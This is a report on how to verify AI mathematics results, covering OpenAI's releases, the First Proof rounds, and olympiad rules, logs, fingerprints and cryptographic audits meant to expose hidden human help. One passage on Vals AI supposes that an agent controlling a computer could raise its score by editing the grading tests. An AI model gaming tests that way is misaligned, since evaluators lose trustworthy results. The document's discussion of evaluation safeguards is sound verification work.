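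Marcus adds that if AI had reached general intelligence, it wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. But no mathematician had managed the proof in 167 years, and nobody concludes that mathematicians lack general intelligence. The need for guidance affects who deserves credit for the proof, but it is weak evidence about how broad Claude's abilities are.

OpenAI reported much less human involvement in the 372 results it released on 6 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. However, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the results came with their prompts. For the other 362, readers have to rely on the company's account of what people told the model, much as they did with its olympiad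 run.

The claim is plausible because people outside OpenAI describe working the same way. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), by a mathematician at Ohio State University, gives a tongue-in-cheek recipe for solving an open problem with a public model. The user pastes in the problem, perhaps with some encouragement but no subtle coaching, and waits an hour or two.

A person can also contribute by choosing which results to announce. All six problems in an olympiad count, but a company can try thousands of open problems and publish only its successes. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer, it did not say how many others it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

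For the October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported 372 results, a rate of about 9 per cent. It described 63 per cent of those results as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an earlier agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, without human help. These rates are remarkable for problems that had defeated specialists, but they also mean that a model which solves one famous problem will usually fail on the next.

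The origins of AI results are now disputed in research too. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. De Toffoli and Duede describe a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians and the AI had each contributed.

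### What First Proof found about autonomy

First Proof, a research-level test that a group of mathematicians set up, ran for three rounds in 2026. In each round, AI systems tried ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Control over human input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The entrants | None | OpenAI thought at least 5 of its 10 proofs were likely correct |
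| June | First Proof | One attempt, no interaction | At least one of four systems solved 7 of 10 |
| October | First Proof | One attempt, no interaction | The best of five systems solved 9 of 10 |

The February round could not show that AI models worked autonomously. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, several entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between people and models. When the organisers tested AI models themselves, the models produced only two correct proofs, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof.

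OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shows how much people can contribute to a result credited to a model. Staff chose among the model's attempts, passed on experts' comments, and sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. The model was also still in training that week. It solved two problems at first, then a third, and a fourth two days later, so the proofs came from several versions of it. OpenAI disclosed all this and admitted that the process was not as clean as a proper evaluation requires.

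For the June round, the organisers ran every system on a machine they controlled. Each system had 24 hours to solve the ten problems and could not ask anyone anything. About 30 experts marked the anonymised solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". Some doubt remains, presumably because the underlying models still ran on their developers' servers.

The results make it hard to argue that AI needs a mathematician's hidden help to do research-level proofs. One system solved problem 5, about a randomly disturbed equation, within the 24 hours, with a new approach that impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who posed the problem had needed four to five weeks. But the time a person needs is evidently a poor guide to whether a machine can solve a problem, since no system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT about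 two weeks of part-time work.

Problem 2 shows that a system can solve a problem autonomously without being original. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still be twisted and joined into a Möbius band. For First Proof he restated the problem with a different kind of map, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Several of the solutions copied his terms and even his labels without citing him.

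This still takes skill, and mathematicians adapt one another's proofs all the time. More strikingly, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, and two papers based on it, in solutions from OpenAI's October results to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

In October, OpenAI's public GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems by itself for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold built on Astra and other models, solved 9 for $1,888. First Proof shows that OpenAI's claims of autonomy are credible, but it tests only models that the public can use, so it has not verified anything about the internal models that produced OpenAI's most famous results.

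The October round also provides the most direct evidence on whether olympiad skill carries over to research. One of the five systems used Kimi K3, the open-weight model that scored 42 on the 2026 IMO problems in one unofficial test and 35 in another, both well above the gold cutoff. All of that system's First Proof submissions contained major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025.

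Kimi K3 ran inside a different scaffold in each test, and a poor scaffold can lower a model's score. Contamination might also have raised its olympiad scores. But these factors alone can't easily explain a gap between gold level and zero. Buzzard's comparison with his younger self fits Kimi K3 well, and anyone judging it only by its olympiad scores would have badly overestimated it.

### Freelance projects and other work

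*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, work that has little to do with proofs. The best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5 per cent of the projects, three months after two AI systems had reached gold level at the IMO. Those two systems were not yet public, so they were probably not among the agents tested, but the result suggests that people could infer little from the medal about how well AI would do ordinary paid work.

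Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026. No system limited to mathematics could reach that score, and it is much better evidence of general ability than any olympiad result. The score also means that the model fell short of a professional on most of the projects. GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven research problems in First Proof, scored only about 21 per cent.

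OpenAI's agents are just as uneven at the company's own research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that they completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents still failed at about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though an OpenAI model has settled a question that had been open for 80 years.

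One explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, as Lean can check a proof. A design is harder to check because a client may dislike it for reasons nobody wrote down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Litt's remark about unclear rewards also fits this explanation.

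Software security partly fits this explanation, because a researcher can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI accounted for most of the increase in flaws disclosed in 2026 in the programs cURL and OpenSSL, but only a small share of the increase in Firefox and Microsoft products. OpenAI's low figure for serving code fits less well because engineers can test code too, so being able to check a result evidently helps but isn't enough.

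A gold medal is also less informative about a model now that nearly all the leading ones could earn it. Litt told Epoch AI in early 2026 that every frontier model had basically reached gold on the previous IMO, and he treated that as a baseline. Medal-level mathematics therefore can't explain why Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, a difference that had to be measured by testing both models on the projects.

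## Which competition rules can expose undisclosed help?

Student olympiads seldom have to prove that someone cheated, because they make cheating physically difficult. The 2026 contest rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) forbid all contact between contestants and their team leaders from when the leaders see a day's tasks until that day's contest ends. Contestants may not bring a watch, a bag or a memory stick into the room. Staff inspect any keyboard a student wants to use and reject it if it can store programmed functions. Sending a single "ping", a tiny message that tests whether another computer is reachable, can lead to disqualification.

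The IMO controls its exam room in similar ways. In 2026, no student could enter after 9:00, half an hour into the exam, and no two students from the same team could be out of the room at the same time. The Jury can disqualify a whole team for a violation. Countries may sit the exam remotely only in an emergency such as a war or an earthquake, and in 2026 any that did would not have received the problem shortlist.

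Competition rules against undisclosed help depend on organisers controlling the room. A company's AI system runs on the company's own computers, and its staff can type something into them at any time. Organisers can take away a student's phone, but they may have to leave an AI system connected to a network so that it can receive the problems. If the company never entered the competition, organisers also can't disqualify it.

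Canada's Repêchage was an unsupervised take-home test that could lead to a place on the national IMO team. Bradford (2026), a high-school student in New York, reports in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that the cutoff reached a perfect score for the first time, and that the test then ended because of concerns about cheating. Results at supervised contests had hardly changed.

This is one student's account, and an easy paper can also raise a cutoff. But we would expect this contrast with supervised contests if some entrants had used AI at home. With the cutoff at full marks, the organisers could no longer use the scores to separate honest students from the rest. A company's olympiad run is also a take-home exam, except that everyone present works for the company.

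### Publishing the program before the exam

In 2019 a group of researchers, including Kevin Buzzard and Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal. They drafted rules against hidden help years before any system could have competed. The AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a formal proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. It would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no internet access, no partial credit and no limit on computing power. Before the first day of the olympiad, its developers would have to release it as open-source software that others could easily run.

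The early release is the most useful of these rules. If a developer adds a hint after seeing the problems, the public copy won't contain it, and anyone can run that copy to see whether it still finds the proofs. The rule doesn't protect against a leak before the release. A careless or dishonest translator could also include the answer when writing the formal statements.

None of the entries that the IMO marked in 2025 and 2026 is known to have met this condition. NVIDIA came closest by releasing its models and code after the contest. A company that sells access to its best model would give away its product by publishing the model, so a contest with this rule would probably lack the systems people most want to check.

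### AIMO: the organisers run the program

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) in 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Teams competing for its progress prizes upload a program to Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and Kaggle runs it without an internet connection on new problems that the teams have not seen. While the contest is open, teams can test their programs on one hidden set of problems, but another hidden set decides the final ranking, so a team can't win by adjusting its program to the scores it has already seen.

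NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how a company team won one of these contests against more than 2,200 other teams. Its model answered 34 of 50 problems correctly in five hours on four L4 chips. Nobody on the team could have sent the model a hint during the run or picked among its drafts. Any advice in the program had to be general, because the team wrote the program before seeing the problems.

The drawback of this control is that entries must run on a small computer. Four chips running for five hours provide 20 GPU-hours, or 0.4 per problem. NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO used about 800 GPU-hours per problem, two thousand times as much. The four L4 chips also have only 96 gigabytes of memory in total. That is too little for the 280-billion-parameter model that Xiaohongshu released in August 2026, which would take up 140 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

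The NVIDIA team's contest also asked only for whole-number answers, which a program could mark, not proofs. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts grade proofs for six IMO-style problems. It accepts only systems based on OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus, three families of "fully open" models. Their developers publish the training data as well as the trained parameters, so anyone can search the data for an older version of a problem. Even strict supervision during the exam can't reveal that kind of contamination. However, we can learn little from these models' results about the private systems behind the famous scores.

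### The AI olympiad's track for models

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a contest in which school students build machine-learning systems. It announced a separate track for AI entrants at its 2026 edition in Astana, Kazakhstan. To accommodate companies that would never upload their best model, the rules have each entrant run its system on its own hardware. The system writes code to solve the tasks and sends it to Kaggle, which scores every entry in the same environment.

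The rules set two six-hour windows, on 4 and 6 August, with three problems in each and at most 50 submissions per problem. Entrants receive the tasks when the students start work on them. People may start the run, watch the output and restart a service that has failed, but they may not solve, correct, debug or edit anything, and the model has to submit its own answers. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a page of questions and answers for entrants, the organisers supply both the short starting prompt and the prompt that an operator may use if the system stops by itself.

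Entrants have to declare whether the run involved internet access, code execution, search tools, outside libraries, multiple agents, private tools, or prompts and scaffolding written by people. They are also expected to publish how long the run took, its cost in dollars and the number of tokens it used. The rules don't forbid internet access, but the students are still working when the AI session begins, so there should be no solutions online for a system to find.

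The fixed starting prompt removes the easiest way to give a hint, but an employee could still read the tasks when the window opens, add a hint to the scaffold's own instructions, and then start the run. This would break the rules, but someone would have to notice it. If entrants had to submit a fingerprint of the scaffold the day before, the organisers could detect the change by checking the fingerprint against the files used in the run.

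IOAI's documents describe two ways of verifying a result. The rules allow awards only for open-weight or publicly accessible models whose results the jury can independently reproduce. Private models are ranked for reference only. The page for entrants instead ties medals to confidential execution traces, which are timestamped records of all inputs and outputs of the models and tools, including system prompts written by people. Under the page's terms, a private model seems eligible for a medal if its traces reveal no problems. The page gives a later registration deadline than the rules, so it may reflect a change of policy.

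By rerunning a system, the jury can show that it doesn't need help, but not that it had none on the day. An accurate trace would show what happened on the day, but the entrant produces it on its own machines and submits it in the following weeks, which leaves time to edit it. The jury can compare the trace with an independent source, the submissions Kaggle received, which can number up to 300 per entrant over the six problems. An entrant who forged a trace would have to account for each submission at the right time.

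IOAI also made it harder to hide a failure by barring entrants from withdrawing after they take part in a session. After seeing its percentile scores, an entrant can still choose within 48 hours to appear under a pseudonym, which makes it ineligible for a medal. The ranking would show how many systems did badly, but a company could keep its name off a poor result.

The arrangement has some conflicts of interest. Each entrant may nominate a jury representative, subject to approval, although IOAI's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. Sponsors can enter two systems for free, while other organisations pay €25,000 for a second. IOAI also warns that taking part does not certify a model.

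Under the timetable, IOAI could have announced the awards by about 21 September. It does not appear to have published any results by early December, so it isn't clear how many companies took part, how many handed over traces, or whether the jury rejected anyone.

### The informatics olympiad: supervision for some

The informatics olympiad tried supervising AI entrants in 2025, at short notice. According to the minutes of IOI (2025), one AI company took part on site in Sucre, Bolivia, and two took part remotely, starting an hour after the students each day. Staff checked the on-site company, including that it had no internet access. The remote companies were subject only to an "honour system", according to the minutes.

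The IOI regulated what companies could claim. The company on site could say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction. The remote companies had to say that their participation was "not verified or supervised in any way" with regard to human interaction. All of them had to wait a week after the start of the closing ceremony and get the IOI's approval before publishing. The IOI also asked them to describe all human interaction in as much detail as possible.

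The required wording took almost no effort to include, and it would have been very useful at the IMO that summer, where readers had to work out for themselves that the president's confirmation of Google's score covered the proofs but not how the system had produced them. Enforcement was weak, though. When the committee first discussed the plan, the companies had signed no agreements, and there was a protocol only for the company on site. The companies were also paying the olympiad what the treasurer called substantial amounts. An organiser who depends on such payments has a reason not to ask awkward questions, although nothing in the minutes suggests that this happened.

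Afterwards the scientific committee recommended accepting only on-site results as official. It wanted "no room for cheating", such as uncontrolled human intervention or leaked tasks. In a straw poll, national delegates supported an AI competition by 32 votes to 1, with a strong push to hold it only on site.

The main obstacle to an on-site rule is the size of the systems. NVIDIA's informatics run in 2026 used up to 760 high-end chips, which an organiser can't put in a contest hall. A company could bring a laptop connected to its own data centre, but the work would then take place away from the staff monitoring it. An on-site rule therefore works best for systems that fit on a few machines.

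In IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, the president proposed an AI competition for 2026, run in a "more proper and formal way" than in 2025. The secretary pointed out that the committee had not yet agreed to one. The committee formed a working group, and one member said there had to be a clear plan by June. The August contest rules don't mention AI entrants, and the IOI does not appear to have published an official AI ranking.

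NVIDIA took part unofficially and without supervision. Its system, which Ficek and colleagues built, used the students' submission platform, so the organisers can check when each program arrived and how many there were. They can't tell from the platform whether a person helped write the programs, so outsiders have less assurance about NVIDIA's conduct than they had about the company on site in 2025.

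Vals AI, an independent tester, has since run public models on informatics tasks from three years, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100 per cent. It reports that the 2026 tasks came out after these models had finished training. After each run, it also checks that the grading files are unchanged, because an agent that controls a computer could raise its score by editing the tests. These results make NVIDIA's 535.4 points less surprising, though they come from other models.

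### What the IMO required in 2026

Most public information about the IMO's conditions for AI systems in 2026 comes from one entrant, Xiaohongshu. According to its account, as reported by InternetUA, the organisers banned human intervention, gave companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and set a deadline for submitting solutions. Moshkov and colleagues independently confirm that the organisers supplied the problem statements.

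Neither the IMO's general regulations nor its 2026 annual regulations mention AI entrants, and the IMO does not appear to have published separate rules for them. None of the published accounts mentions an observer at any company's run. So as far as outsiders can tell, there was only the entrants' word that they had followed the ban on human intervention.

Such a ban still has some value. A company that breaks it is lying rather than exploiting a vague expectation, and an employee who knows about it has something definite to report. But the organisers could have detected little apart from a late submission. The protection a deadline gives depends on its length, which neither Xiaohongshu nor the IMO has published. Several days would be ample time to copy solutions from the web, and even a few hours would be enough for a former medallist to write up an easy problem.

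The IMO could have prevented most copying from the web by giving AI companies each paper during the students' exam. In Shanghai, students worked from 8:30 to 13:00, and nobody could enter the exam room after 9:00. If companies had received each paper at 9:00 and had 4.5 hours, they would have had to submit by 13:30, when hardly any solutions would have been public. The companies couldn't have passed anything to the students, who were already in a supervised room without phones.

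Written conditions would also take little work to add. The annual regulations already let deputy leaders try the exam under conditions the host sets, without counting as participants. A similar clause for AI systems could state the deadline, the permitted tools and what entrants must keep for inspection. Readers could then check a company's claim against the rule instead of the company's description of it.

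### What observers and logs can catch

An observer can notice things that no log records, such as mathematicians working in the next room. Observers are also relatively cheap. The IMO charged 20,000 yuan in 2026 for an observer who stayed with a team leader, which is probably less than the cost of electricity and chips for a single large run. But an observer who only watches a screen can't see what happens in a data centre, so it is better if the observer enters the problems and the company's staff have no access to the accounts until the run is over. First Proof's organisers took this approach in June 2026 by running every system from a machine they controlled.

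Full logs can reveal hints, searches and human choices among drafts, provided that nobody edits them. Organisers can detect later edits if each new log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one and the system sends them the latest fingerprint every few minutes. If an employee types a hint at 10:42 and deletes it from the log that evening, the fingerprints of all later entries change and no longer match the ones the organisers received.

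The employee could avoid this by keeping the hint out of the log from the start. To catch that, an auditor with access to the model can test whether it would plausibly have written the logged text by feeding the text back in and checking the probability the model assigns to each token. A passage will often contain many tokens with very low probability if a person wrote it or if the model was responding to a hint missing from the log.

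This check takes much less time than the original run, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to write new text token by token. The check isn't conclusive, since a model sometimes writes something surprising without help. Small rounding differences between chips also change the probabilities slightly, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

Logs can be very large. In the first round alone, NVIDIA's IMO system wrote 384 proofs for each problem and judged each proof 16 times, producing more than 39,000 texts for the six problems. Checking a random sample is much more likely to catch large-scale fraud than a single hint. If a company has replaced ten of the 1,000 passages in a log, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it has replaced only one, the chance is 10 per cent.

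The auditor should start with the six submitted proofs and trace each one back through its drafts and corrections. A hint that affected the result should have left evidence in these entries, which are usually a small part of the log. The log should also show how the system ranked its proofs. If the system ranked another proof above the submitted one, somebody probably overruled the system.

The main drawback of these rules is the loss of confidentiality. A reasoning trace can reveal how a company trains its models, and a competitor could train its own models on the trace. To limit this risk, IOAI shows traces only to the jury members who verify them. The public has to trust those members, though they have less reason than the company to overlook a problem.

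### What a fingerprint proves

The fingerprints come from a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. A company can therefore give the organisers the code without showing them the model. Computing the code for a 280-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take less than ten minutes at one gigabyte per second.

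The fingerprint's date matters more than its cost. Team leaders saw the 2026 shortlist on 10 July, so a fingerprint from 9 July would protect against a leak from a leader. It wouldn't protect against a leak from the shortlist committee or a problem's author, since countries had to propose problems by 17 April. A fingerprint from before the proposals would protect against leaks from almost everyone, but the company would have to enter a model that was three months old.

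AI has also created a new way for problems to leak. Anyone who uses a hosted chatbot to write or check a secret problem sends it to the chatbot's developer, and the text might then end up in training data without anybody intending to cheat. The IOI's scientific committee reported that 9 of the 57 tasks proposed for 2026 were low-quality and AI-generated.

A fingerprint of the model shows only that the files existed on a certain date. The organisers still need evidence that the company used those files in the run, for example by feeding the log back into the model. They should also allow only one fingerprint per entry, because otherwise a company could submit fingerprints of fifty versions and later reveal the version that did best.

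Companies can fingerprint their solutions as well. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of its proofs in July 2025, it could have kept quiet until the students had celebrated and still shown later that it already had the proofs. This works for a long proof, but for a short answer, the company should add a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could discover that the answer is "2112" by computing the fingerprints of the first ten thousand numbers.

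### Neutral machines and cryptographic proof

Organisers who run the system on machines they control, as AIMO does, don't need to trust the entrant's log. The chips for a run like NVIDIA's at the IMO would cost about $14,400, which a contest of this kind can afford, but about 530 of them would have to work at once to fit the run into the two 4.5-hour sessions. The bigger obstacle is that a company would have to put its model weights, its most valuable file, on someone else's computers.

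Some chips can reduce that risk with a feature called confidential computing. The company sends the model in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip also signs a statement with a secret key built in by its manufacturer. The statement contains a fingerprint of the running software, and this software can check the model's fingerprint before loading it. Outsiders can then verify the signature and compare the fingerprints with those the company lodged earlier.

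This might also work in a company's own data centre, but less securely, because the company has physical access to the machines, and researchers with such access have extracted secret keys from machines of this kind. The manufacturer also has to be trustworthy. NVIDIA is the leading maker of these chips, so if it entered an olympiad with its own hardware, it would in effect be vouching for itself.

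A zero-knowledge proof is a purely mathematical method that doesn't require trusting the chip. It lets a company prove that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular output from a given input, without revealing any of the model's parameters. The company turns the model's calculation into a huge system of equations and computes a short certificate that the equations hold. A verifier can check the certificate quickly, and the company has practically no chance of making a valid certificate for a false statement.

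Producing the certificate takes far more computing than running the model. If it took a thousand times as much, which would have been respectable for a large language model a couple of years ago, certifying NVIDIA's whole run would take 4.8 million GPU-hours and cost about $14.4 million. A company could avoid most of that expense by certifying only the steps that led to the six submitted proofs.

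Even a perfect certificate can't rule out hidden help. An employee could write a proof, tell the model to "repeat this text", and truthfully certify that the model produced the output. The organisers would have to see the whole input to notice. A certificate also can't show whether the model trained on a leaked solution or how many other runs the company discarded. Cryptographic proof would therefore be a poor place to start. Registering entrants, giving them the problems while the students are still in the exam room, and collecting fingerprints during the run would cost much less and cover more kinds of help.

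The table shows whether each measure prevents or detects five kinds of concealed aid. "Prevents" means the measure blocks the usual route, and "detects" means an honest and competent checker would probably notice the aid. Each row shows the effect of one measure used alone.

| Measure | Leak before the exam | Finding solutions online during the run | A person adds a hint or a proof | A person picks the draft | Hiding a failed run |
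|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on human help, without checks | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Problems released while students are working | Misses | Mostly prevents | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Registration, with no withdrawal or pseudonym | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects, for registered runs |
| Observer who only watches a screen | Misses | May detect | May detect | May detect | Misses |
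| Observer who controls the accounts | Misses | May detect | Mostly prevents | Prevents | Prevents, for that run |
| Log handed over weeks later | Misses | Detects, if unedited | Detects, if unedited | Detects, if unedited | Misses |
| Log with live fingerprints, checked against the model | Misses | Detects | Usually detects | Detects | Detects a swapped run |
| Fingerprint of model and prompts before the shortlist | Detects later changes to the files | Misses | Detects hints added to those files | Misses | Misses |
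| Jury reruns a public model offline | Misses | Detects, if the score falls | Detects, if the score falls | Detects, if the score falls | May detect a lucky run |
| Organisers run the program offline on hidden problems | Misses | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents, for official runs |
| Cryptographic proof of which model ran | Misses | Detects, if the input is disclosed | Detects, if the input is disclosed | Misses | Misses |
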